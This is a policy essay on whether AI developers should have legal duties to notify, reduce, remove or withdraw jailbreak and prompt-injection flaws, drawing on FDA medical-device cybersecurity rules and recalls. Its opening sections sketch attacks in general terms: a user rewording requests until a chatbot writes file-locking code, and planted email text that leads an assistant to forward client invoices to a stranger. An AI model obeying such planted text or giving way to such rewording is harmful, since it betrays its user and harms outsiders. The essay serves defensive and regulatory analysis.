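# Treating jailbreaks and prompt injection as safety defects that must be fixed

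## What jailbreaks and prompt injection are, and what a duty to fix them would mean

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's commercial AI model Claude Fable 5 after a warning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The researchers had found a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A related flaw, prompt injection, lets an outsider plant instructions in a web page or email, and the model then follows those instructions against its user's interest.

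Medical device makers have legal duties when someone finds a security flaw in a pacemaker or an infusion pump. Depending on the danger, they may have to report the flaw, repair it, warn patients or take the product off the market. Whether AI companies should have similar duties depends a good deal on what it would mean to "fix" a language model, which depends on how the model handles text.

### One stream of text

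A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. It adds that token to the end and repeats. The system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the service), the user's question, and any document or email the service has fetched are all part of the same sequence of tokens. So anyone who can add text to the sequence has some influence over the output.

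Most software can keep commands and content apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases. For years, attackers typed database commands into ordinary web forms, and badly written sites ran them. The fix was a way of writing queries that makes the database always treat a visitor's input as content. Language models have no equivalent, because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the earlier example of the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could operate the switches by whistling. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

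Developers do add partial boundaries between instructions and outside text. Some of the methods that *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) reviews mark or transform outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as an instruction. Others train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over everything else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates labels and delimiters as useful engineering that still falls short of a hard security boundary. The model has learned to respect them most of the time, but they don't force it to, so an attacker can look for exceptions.

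Could better training turn the sign into a lock? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot, for models of the usual design. The first step of their proof is a guessing problem. Someone picks one of the lists of numbers inside the model and has to say whether it came from trusted instructions or from untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

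P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ inside the model. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap, and only at 1 does the error vanish. But words like "you" and "write" occur in instructions and in ordinary documents alike, and the model starts from the same list of numbers for a word wherever the word came from, so there is always some overlap. The second step is that numbers from both sources flow together into the computations that settle whether the model refuses a request or uses a tool. The third is that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of writing down the same content.

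Pant and colleagues prove the overlap only for single words as they enter the model. They assume it for the later stages, where each list of numbers has absorbed its context. More importantly, the theorem shows only that the error rate can't be zero, which is as consistent with one error in a billion as with one in three. It is therefore a strong argument against a law that demands a guarantee, but hardly an argument at all against one that demands a low failure rate. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that enforce the separation by construction, for example by having an outside program decide whether the model may use a tool.

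### Who attacks and who gets hurt

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the main user of a system tries to get round the restrictions on its output. For example, a man asks a chatbot to write a program that would lock up the files of the hospital that dismissed him. The model refuses, but he spends the evening rewording the request until it complies. If his wording works only for this program, the jailbreak is narrow. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts universal jailbreaks in the most worrying category and adds that nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

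Suppose an accountant lets an AI assistant read her email and send replies. A stranger emails her, and one paragraph of his message tells the assistant to forward this month's client invoices to him. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model receives the stranger's paragraph in the same sequence of text as her request, and the assistant sends him the invoices. This is prompt injection. The stranger only had to get some text in front of the assistant, which he did without access to her account.

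Organizations use these terms differently. NIST also uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user supplies the overriding text, and calls the accountant's case "indirect". Microsoft, in guidance on its security blog, counts indirect prompt injection as one of two families of jailbreak. But both organizations sort attacks by who carries them out, and that seems the right distinction for legal purposes.

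In the hospital case, the user is the attacker. He has lost nothing and has no reason to report the flaw, and a warning to all users would mostly inform other attackers. The harm would fall on the hospital and its patients, who have no contract with the AI company and may never have heard of it. A duty to fix jailbreaks is therefore a duty to outsiders, which the company must carry out against the wishes of some of its customers. The attacker also chose to do wrong, which complicates any claim that the company caused the harm.

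The accountant, by contrast, is the victim. She used the product as intended and it harmed her. She would want to know about the flaw, and she could act on a warning by disconnecting her mailbox. She is in a similar position to a patient whose insulin pump a stranger can access by radio, so the comparison with medical devices seems much stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may still be the bigger problem, because an attack on a hospital can hurt far more people than a leaked invoice.

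The two flaws also differ in what can be done about them. In the accountant's case, the assistant does harm by taking an action, and ordinary software can block actions. A few lines of code could stop the assistant from sending anything to a new address until she clicks to approve it, no matter what the model has read. David C recommends protections of this kind over attempts to filter out hostile text, and repeats the rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under that rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't send invoices anywhere.

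Such limits can also fail. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) covers a talk in which security researcher Ariel Fogel described attacks where a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands he needed. Fogel also pointed out that prompt injection is more serious once a model can act, since an injection that used to produce a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions.

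The hospital has no such switch. The harm is in the text of the answer, so someone or something has to judge whether that text is dangerous. A commercial chatbot produces too many answers for people to check, so another AI system has to do it, and that system can also make mistakes and be tricked.

### The layers of safeguards

Because no safeguard is reliable alone, companies stack them, an approach known as defence in depth. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 gives a fair picture of the usual layers:

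- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous.
- Access limits reserve some versions for selected customers. Fable 5 has a sibling, Mythos 5, with the same underlying model and fewer safeguards, which Anthropic released only to a small number of trusted partners.
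- Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. For this purpose, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customers' data for 30 days.

A product like the accountant's assistant needs a further layer, the limits on what it may do without asking.

Anthropic deliberately has the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak may therefore get past a classifier and produce nothing worse than routine programming help. The company says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this minor sort. The margin also means that the system refuses some reasonable requests from honest users.

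### Who is in a position to fix anything

The accountant's assistant probably comes from a small software firm that rents its model from a much larger company. The larger company is the developer, which trains and maintains the model. The small firm is the deployer, which builds the model into a product or service. One company can be both, as Anthropic is with its own chatbot. The developer can retrain the model or add a classifier, while the deployer decides whether the assistant may send mail without approval. NIST notes that a weakness in one widely used model can affect a wide range of products built on it, and that each product can open new routes of attack. A duty that applies to only one of the two companies will therefore miss some possible repairs, and for prompt injection it may miss the best ones.

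All this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training. The developer cannot change or withdraw copies that other people hold, and NIST lists open weights among the things that let an attacker remove refusal behaviour completely. The developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch. A deployer who runs a downloaded copy can still add a classifier to screen its inputs and outputs, but a user who wants forbidden help will not add one.

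### Four duties under one word

A "duty to fix" could mean at least four things, and they differ enormously in what they demand.

A duty to notify requires the company to tell the government, deployers, users, or all of them about the flaw. It doesn't require the company to change the model, so even developers of open-weight models could comply. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to inform the relevant government bodies when it identifies significant jailbreaks.

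A duty to reduce the risk requires the company to bring the danger down to an acceptable level by any means that work, even if the flaw itself remains. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic describes this as a change to the safeguards around the model and does not mention changing the model itself. Removing the email assistant's ability to send messages without being asked would also reduce the risk without fixing the flaw.

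A duty to remove the flaw is much heavier, since the attack must stop working altogether. That is reasonable to require for databases, but probably not for language models. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the British agency sells no models, and the argument from the single text stream supports both claims. If the law required full removal, every developer would be in breach on the day of release. A milder duty would cover only the particular jailbreak that someone has reported. This is more workable, though someone would have to decide how different an attack must be to count as new.

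A duty to withdraw requires the company to stop offering the product. This is technically easy for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, and it can take effect within hours. For an open-weight model, withdrawal can only stop new downloads from the developer.

People in this debate tend to use "fix", "patch" and "recall" as if their meanings were obvious. In the June dispute, according to a White House adviser whom Nolan quotes, officials asked Anthropic to fix the issue or withdraw the model. If "fix" meant blocking the reported technique, the company did so in under three weeks. If it meant making the model impossible to jailbreak, which Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) listed as one option while conceding that it may be unattainable, then withdrawal may have been the only option. "Patch" usually demands less. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*,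 wants the government to disclose a jailbreak to the company in confidence and give it a set period to patch its safeguards and verify the result, with tougher measures only if that fails. Because she refers to patching safeguards, this is a duty to reduce the risk, with withdrawal as a fallback.

The meaning of "recall" varies even more. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, uses it to mean taking the products off the market until someone can fix them, like a car with defective brakes. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) uses it for withdrawing AI companions for children until their makers have redesigned them. Neither piece is about jailbreaks; the first responds to incidents caused by agents, the second to harm to children's development. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* applies the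 word to the June order, an export restriction that required no redesign. When Maldonado writes that open-weight models cannot be recalled, she means that copies already released cannot be retrieved. In US medical device law, a recall includes a repair in the field, so a manufacturer can carry one out while the device stays in use. Under that definition, a classifier update that reaches every user overnight could itself be a recall, whereas under Marcus's it could at most end one.

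## The rules for fixing security flaws in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, expects manufacturers to keep the risk that security flaws pose to patients acceptably low, but it does not require devices to be free of flaws. Its main guidance on flaws discovered after sale, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), is based on the premise that nobody can completely secure a device or the network around it. A manufacturer that can't remove a flaw may rely on a compensating control, which is a measure outside the device that reduces the risk, such as a hospital network that keeps unauthorized users from reaching the device. A letter to customers can also count as remediation, but only if it tells them how to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

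The core of device practice is a duty to reduce risk. The FDA's guidance isn't law, and "should" in it marks a recommendation, so manufacturers may satisfy the underlying statutes and regulations in another way. For example, the U.S. Code's *Records and reports on devices* says they must make the reports that the government reasonably requires by regulation.

### From a report to a rating

Suppose a security researcher finds an unused open communication port on an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. An outsider may be able to connect to the pump through this port, so the researcher writes to the manufacturer. (The FDA works through a similar flaw without specifying the type of device.)

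The manufacturer should already have a policy for coordinated disclosure, in which flaws are reported privately and published after an agreed delay. The manufacturer should acknowledge the researcher's message and check whether its other products have the same open port.

Next the manufacturer estimates how easily someone could exploit the flaw. Engineers can often use past failure rates to predict ordinary breakdowns, but these are a poor guide to attacks because attackers choose their moment and method. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a companion guidance on what manufacturers should submit before sale, concludes that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data. The 2016 guidance allows manufacturers to assume a reasonable worst case or set the probability of harm to one, but the FDA suggests that they instead use a scoring system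 such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS scores depend partly on whether the attacker has to be physically present, what access he needs beforehand and whether working attack code exists.

The manufacturer then asks what would happen to a patient if an attack succeeded. The FDA offers a five-level scale, which it takes from an international standard for device safety:

| Level | Harm to the patient |
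|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional treatment |
| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

The flaw the researcher found could be catastrophic, because an attacker who could change the pump's dose might kill someone. A similar flaw in a thermometer would usually do less harm.

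A matrix combines the two ratings, with exploitability on one axis and severity on the other. A flaw that is easy to exploit and could kill is an uncontrolled risk, meaning the remaining danger to patients is unacceptable. One that is hard to exploit and could cause only discomfort is a controlled risk, meaning the remaining danger is acceptable. The FDA admits that the answer may be unclear for flaws between these extremes, but it wants manufacturers to choose one or the other in every case. Protections already in place count towards the rating.

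An unused port can be a controlled or an uncontrolled risk, depending on the device's design. In one of the FDA's examples, the design prevents anyone from loading unauthorized software remotely, so an attacker would need physical access and the risk is controlled. In another, nothing in the design prevents this, and the risk is uncontrolled. A rule that listed forbidden types of flaw would treat both cases the same and so get one of them wrong.

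The weak point is that manufacturers rate the risk themselves. They choose the scoring tool, draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and apply both to their own products, knowing that an unacceptable rating will mean much more work. The FDA asks them to define and document their method, which helps later inspectors, but no outsider has to agree with the rating when the manufacturer makes it.

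The FDA also defines harm narrowly, as injury or damage to patients' health. A leak of their medical records doesn't count, although privacy law may apply. In one of the FDA's examples, a flaw in a chemistry analyzer's database would let an intruder read patients' information but not alter it, and the FDA considers the risk controlled. By that standard, the leak of the accountant's invoices would count as little or no harm, so anyone who uses the matrix for AI will have to broaden its definition of harm.

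### What the rating leads to

If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can close the port in a regular software update. The FDA calls this a routine update or patch and treats it as an improvement to the device. The update typically needs no advance review, and the manufacturer generally doesn't have to report it under Part 806, the regulation on corrections and removals of devices. Makers of devices with premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk products such as pacemakers, mention such changes in their annual reports. This seems sensible, because manufacturers would probably release fewer small patches if each one required a filing with the regulator.

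If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should act as quickly as possible. It has to test that the repair works and doesn't expose the device to other risks. It must also report to the FDA. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, Part 806 generally gives a manufacturer 10 working days to send written notice of a correction or removal begun to reduce a risk to health.

However, the FDA does not intend to enforce this reporting rule for a flaw that meets four conditions:

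- The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of it, the manufacturer tells customers and users, identifies interim compensating controls and draws up a plan to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
- Within 60 days of learning of it, the manufacturer fixes the flaw, validates the change and distributes the fix. A compensating control can serve as the long-term solution if it makes the risk acceptable.
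- The manufacturer is an active member of an information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO), a body through which companies exchange warnings about threats, and gives it a copy of whatever it tells customers.

The notice to customers must describe the flaw and its likely impact, list any compensating controls and promise further information about a fix. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on Postmarket Cybersecurity for Medical Devices*, the FDA's January 2016 draft gave manufacturers 30 days both to notify users and to reduce the risk. The final version kept the 30-day deadline for notifying users but allowed 60 days for the fix.

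A manufacturer that needs 90 days for a repair instead of 60 loses the exemption and has to file a report, but missing the 60 days does not itself break the law. Leaving an uncontrolled risk unremediated is more serious. According to a separate passage of the guidance, the device itself may then violate the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA can take enforcement action.

Three of the FDA's examples show how the conditions work. In the first, a manufacturer has no patch ready when it warns its customers, so it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks. This controls the risk, but the device can't stay disconnected permanently, and the manufacturer distributes a patch within 60 days. In the second, a researcher finds that a password written permanently into the software of a device such as an implanted defibrillator could let a stranger reprogram it. The manufacturer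 distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but doesn't belong to an ISAO, so it must report. In the third, an attack may have contributed to a patient's death. No exemption applies, and the manufacturer files one report about the death and another about the correction.

Under this bargain, the FDA gets faster repairs and shared warnings but learns less about what is going wrong. Information that companies share through an ISAO can also qualify for legal protection, which bars regulators from using it and anyone from relying on it in a civil lawsuit. That may make companies more open with one another, but a government that wanted its own record of serious AI flaws would have to change this part of the arrangement before copying it.

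The terms of the 2016 guidance still apply, and the 30 and 60 day periods are unchanged. The FDA has added a note at the front about a new quality management regulation for device makers, which took effect in February 2026. Its 2026 guidance also refers manufacturers to the 2016 document throughout.

### What Congress requires

In December 2022 Congress gave part of this system the force of law by adding section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. The section took effect in March 2023 and applies to anyone who asks the FDA to allow a "cyber device" onto the market, meaning a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads this definition broadly, so a device with only a USB port for occasional servicing counts as able to connect, even if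 the manufacturer did not mean it to go online.

The applicant has to submit a plan to monitor, identify and address flaws in a reasonable time after sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. It also has to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists all the software components in the device, including commercial and open-source ones. Devices share many components, so when someone finds a flaw in one, a manufacturer with this list can quickly tell which of its products use that component.

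Manufacturers must make patches available for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, they must do so as soon as possible, without waiting for the next regular update. The term "known unacceptable" is confusing, because the FDA now explains that such a vulnerability could present only a controlled risk, which the 2016 guidance defines as acceptable. In effect, the regular cycle is for routine patches.

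Congress set no deadline in days for either. The FDA leaves manufacturers to justify their own update cycle, mainly based on risk. A connected thermometer can probably wait longer for updates than a surgical robot, although an attacker may use the thermometer to reach other equipment on the same network.

Manufacturers must "make available" patches, which doesn't require getting them installed. A hospital may wait months to install a patch, for instance because it can't spare the device. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers measure both the time from discovering a flaw to releasing a patch and, as far as they know it, the time from release to installation in all devices in use. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers avoids the delay in installation almost entirely.

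The FDA issued the current version of its companion guidance on February 3, 2026. As Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reported, the new version replaces references to the old quality rules with references to the new ones. Much of its detail goes beyond the statute:

| Subject | What section 524B requires | What the FDA recommends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
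| Repair | Patches on a justified regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws | A stated timeline for each, with reasons, and records of how long repairs take |
| Disclosure | A plan that includes coordinated disclosure | Named staff, sources to monitor, and a description of how customers will hear about fixes |
| Software bill of materials | A list that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | A machine-readable list, with the date when support for each component ends, kept available to users |
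| Security testing | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security | Attempts by testers to break in, a statement of how independent they are, and repeat tests after release, for example every year |

Only the requirements in the middle column bind manufacturers directly. Failing to maintain the required processes or make the required patches available is a prohibited act under the statute. But the recommendations also matter, because manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell. The FDA gives the example of software that relays alarms to a hospital's nursing station. If the software lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat, the agency may ask for more test data and will probably refuse clearance if the data are inadequate. The FDA's leverage under section 524B therefore comes mostly before the sale. A similar duty for AI developers would need another source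 of pressure where they can release models without anyone's permission.

### When a repair is a recall

Part 806 covers corrections and removals. A correction changes the device where it is, for example by repairing, adjusting or relabeling it. A removal takes the device somewhere else. Either one is a recall if the manufacturer does it to address a violation that would justify legal action by the FDA. So when an engineer closes the port on a pump at a patient's bedside, the fix may be a recall if the risk is uncontrolled, but is only an enhancement if the risk is controlled.

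The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger. In class I, there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm to health. In class II, the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In class III, the product is unlikely to harm health. The FDA's 2016 guidance uses the class I wording to warn about uncontrolled risks that nobody has remediated, which suggests how seriously the agency could treat a manufacturer that did nothing.

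Manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one under section 518(e) of the same Act. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm. It then orders the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The agency must give the manufacturer a chance for a hearing before it can turn this order into a recall. It can't take devices back from individual patients, and it must leave them in hospitals if removing them would be more dangerous than keeping them.

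The FDA rarely issues these orders, but its power to do so can still influence manufacturers. A manufacturer that knows the FDA could force a recall has good reason to start one first and keep some control over how it happens. The procedure also requires the agency to weigh the harm of withdrawing a device against the harm of the flaw, since patients may depend on the device. Some users depend on AI models too, though few depend on them as completely as a patient depends on a pacemaker.

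### Software changes approved in advance

A security fix may also need a new FDA clearance or approval before the manufacturer releases it, normally when the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Routine security patches typically don't need one. But the FDA warns that some security changes also affect how the rest of the device works, and that manufacturers should then check whether they need to submit the change for review.

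Suppose a hospital uses a device containing a language model to summarize referral letters, and someone plants text in a letter that makes the summary leave out the patient's allergy. The manufacturer could add a filter in front of the model, which might count as a routine patch if it leaves ordinary summaries unchanged. It could instead retrain the model to resist such text, but retraining can also change summaries of letters nobody tampered with, so the FDA might well regard it as a change to the device's medical function.

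Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers prepare for this with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission each time. The FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes have to be specific enough to test, and the device has to keep its intended use.

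A plan could describe how the manufacturer will respond to new attacks, even though it can't describe attacks that nobody has invented yet. The manufacturer of the letter-reading device might propose to retrain the model on newly reported attacks, run each new version on a fixed set of clinical letters, and release it only if it misses no more allergies than the old one. If the FDA agreed, the manufacturer could release a repair as soon as it passed these tests. But a language model can respond to the same letter in many different ways, so a good score on the fixed set is weaker evidence than it would be for, say, software that only measures heart rate.

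If the manufacturer rents its model from an AI developer, the developer may also replace the model on its own schedule, in ways that the plan doesn't cover. The manufacturer could insist on a frozen version, but then it would miss the developer's security improvements. Either way, it needs a contract that gives it warning of changes and time to test them.

The FDA hasn't settled how to regulate medical devices with generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on the question, including how to assess the devices' risks and monitor them after sale. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

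### Devices that nobody can update

Section 524B applies to manufacturers when they submit an application, so a device that entered the market before March 2023 isn't covered until its manufacturer seeks permission to change it. This gives manufacturers some reason not to change old devices. The FDA reduces the burden by asking for less paperwork when a change is unlikely to affect security.

A note to the statute in the U.S. Code preserves the FDA's existing authority over the safety, including the security, of devices it approved or cleared before December 29, 2022. The 2016 guidance also applies to every device on the market or in use, whatever its age. The obstacle to fixing an older device is often technical. The device may have too little memory for new software, or may run on an operating system whose supplier stopped issuing patches years ago. A duty to patch does nothing for such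 a device, which can only be protected by a compensating control such as disconnecting it from the network.

Someone other than the manufacturer usually has to put that control in place. The FDA recommends that manufacturers announce in advance when support will end and explain how responsibility for the remaining risk will pass to the user. It also recommends that they warn users to expect the risk to grow, because attackers keep finding new methods after the patches stop. Users of open-weight models are in a similar position from the start.

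A large hospital may have staff who can isolate an old pump on a separate network, but a patient with a device at home probably has nobody who can do that. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to consider whether the user can manage the risk before passing it on to them. If the user can't, and the manufacturer can no longer patch the device, the practical choices are to replace it or keep using it with the flaw.

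## What happened when medical devices proved hackable

Several times since 2015, hospitals and patients have had to decide whether to replace a hackable device or live with it. Four cases have good records, and each led to a different remedy:

| Device and manufacturer | Public warning | Fix | Affected in the US | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiq infusion pump (Hospira) | July 2015 | Interim update while hospitals switched pumps | No figure | Stop using it |
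| Pacemakers (St. Jude Medical, later Abbott) | August 2016 | August 2017 | About 465,000 devices | Update it in a clinic |
| MiniMed insulin pumps (Medtronic) | June 2019 | None possible | About 4,000 known patients | Replace it |
| CMS8000 patient monitor (Contec) | January 2025 | July 2025 | No figure | Disconnect it from the network |

The FDA did not know of any patient whom a hacker had harmed in any of these cases.

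### Stop using, replace, disconnect

Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that an intruder on a hospital's network could take control of a Symbiq pump and change the dose. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015), issued on July 31, the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals that used the pump to switch to other pumps as soon as possible, according to the American Hospital Association (2015).

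Hospira had announced in May 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq, according to MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses*, so the FDA was only asking hospitals to bring forward a change they would soon have to make anyway. For the pump's last few months in use, Hospira offered an update that closed its access ports. The FDA had responded more mildly in May 2015 to similar flaws in Hospira's LifeCare pumps. It recommended that hospitals assess the risk and keep those pumps off the internet and untrusted networks, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026).

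A stranger could connect by radio to some of the Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps that patients wear all day, and change the settings or stop the insulin. On June 27, 2019, the FDA announced that Medtronic was recalling the affected models and offering patients other pumps (*Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*). No software update could adequately fix the old ones, according to Health Data Management's *FDA issues cybersecurity warning about Medtronic insulin pumps*.

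Medtronic had identified 4,000 US patients who might be using these pumps and was working with distributors to find others, since it could only replace the pumps of patients it could find. In the meantime, patients could partly protect themselves. The FDA advised them to keep the pump within their control, keep its serial number private and check their glucose levels regularly.

The Contec CMS8000 is a monitor that displays vital signs such as temperature and heartbeat. Every version of its built-in software that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency analyzed had a backdoor, a way in that is hidden from users. In *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), the agency warned that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to a patient's vital signs. It also noted that resellers may market the monitor under other names, so some owners may not have realized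 that the warning applied to them.

In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA advised users to unplug the monitor's network cable and turn off any wireless connection. Anyone who couldn't turn off the wireless, or who depended on remote monitoring, was to stop using the device. Contec's patch arrived five months later and removes the monitor's networking functions altogether, which is roughly what a hospital could already do by unplugging the cable. The patch makes the device safer, but a nurse now has to be at the bedside to read it. For a hospital that bought the monitors to watch many patients from one desk, this is close to having the product withdrawn.

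When the FDA issued the warning, it was aware of no "cybersecurity incidents, injuries, or deaths" related to the flaws. But it also said that a monitor starts sending patients' data out of the hospital once it goes online, so patients could evidently suffer a serious loss of privacy even though the FDA knew of no incidents. More recently, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November on the recall of a widely used medical imaging program with a critical flaw that exposed patients' diagnostic records to attackers.

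### A year to repair a pacemaker

The pacemaker case began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that makes money when the shares it bets against fall, published a report claiming that hackers could attack heart implants made by St. Jude Medical. The company disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). In *Cybersecurity*, a review of security in heart implants, Das, Siroky and colleagues (2020) note that others repeated an attack that was supposed to crash the devices and found that their basic functions kept working. An attack that drained the battery was more serious.

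In January 2017 the FDA confirmed the main problem, which was that an attacker could use an altered home transmitter to send commands to a patient's implant. Patients had these transmitters to collect data from the implant and send it to their doctors. An attacker's commands could run down the battery or cause incorrect pacing or shocks.

Abbott, which acquired St. Jude around this time, made the repair in three steps. *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*, by Qian, Channels and colleagues, gives the dates. A patch for the home transmitters came out on January 9, 2017, new firmware for the pacemakers in late August 2017, and firmware for implanted defibrillators, which can shock a heart out of a dangerous rhythm, in April 2018. Pacemaker patients waited a year after the public report and defibrillator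 patients 20 months, far longer than the 60 days in the FDA's guidance.

An outside security firm verified that the new firmware dealt with the pacemaker flaws, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). The FDA treated the update as a recall, as CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reports, although the pacemakers stayed in patients' chests.

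### The risk of the repair

Abbott couldn't send the new firmware to pacemakers remotely. The patient had to visit a clinic, where someone held a wand over the implant for about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode at 67 beats per minute. In Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter to doctors, the company used its experience with earlier updates to estimate how often this would go wrong. It put the chance of a complete loss of function at 0.003%. About 465,000 pacemakers in the US were eligible, so if every patient had accepted the update, the expected number of disabled pacemakers would have been

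465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14

By the same method, about 107 pacemakers would have lost their settings (0.023%) and about 750 would have gone back to the old firmware after an incomplete update (0.161%).

Fourteen disabled pacemakers would not necessarily cause 14 deaths, because some patients need the device only occasionally, while others depend on it for nearly every heartbeat. Abbott suggested that doctors consider updating dependent patients' pacemakers in a facility that could pace the heart by other means and replace the device immediately.

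The risk of an attack is much harder to estimate than the risk of a failed update. Abbott knew of no attack on any of these pacemakers. An attacker would have to be near the patient, and the Department of Homeland Security thought the attack would be highly complex. If a successful attack were exactly as bad as a failed update, and the new firmware stopped every attack, the update would be worthwhile for a patient whose chance of being attacked over the pacemaker's remaining life was above about 1 in 33,000. Nobody knew whether the true chance was higher or lower than that. Failed updates should also occur at a fairly steady rate, whereas the number of attacks could stay at zero for years and then jump if someone published a working tool.

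So a doctor could reasonably advise against the update. It exposed the patient to a small risk that Abbott had measured, to prevent an attack that nobody had ever seen happen. If the pacemaker failed during the update, the doctor would also have caused the failure. Abbott asked only that doctors discuss the update at the next regular visit, considering the patient's preference, the device's age and how much the patient depended on it.

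CSANZ's *Software upgrade info* (2017), a notice to doctors in Australia and New Zealand, lists the chance of losing the settings as 0.23%, ten times Abbott's figure, and the chance of going back to the old firmware as 0.61% instead of 0.161%. These look like copying errors. They matter because the decision whether to upgrade depended on comparing very small numbers.

### Three quarters of the implants stayed unrepaired

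By September 2019, about 25% of Abbott's active pacemakers and defibrillators had the new firmware, according to Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019). Doctors worldwide had performed about 406,000 updates, which implies that roughly 1.2 million devices still lacked the firmware. The protected share rises even if no more patients accept the update, because new devices come with the firmware installed.

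Saxon, Varma and colleagues (2020) found almost the same share, 24%, in *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates*. According to Qian and colleagues' summary of the results, 9 of 220,500 updated pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 updated defibrillators got stuck in backup mode and needed replacing. At the pacemaker rate, updating all 465,000 US devices would have left about 19 stuck and needing replacement. That is slightly more than the 14 implied by Abbott's estimate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

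Saxon and colleagues also found that patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to get the update. They thought this was justifiable because a few devices had needed replacing. They thought delaying the update was justifiable for other patients too, since nobody had reported a breach of these devices.

The argument about dependent patients is weaker than it looks, because they probably have the most to gain from the update if the attack risk is large enough to justify it for anyone. A patient who can't survive without pacing would suffer more from a failed update, but also more from an attack. The update can take place in a clinic with emergency equipment ready, whereas an attack could come anywhere.

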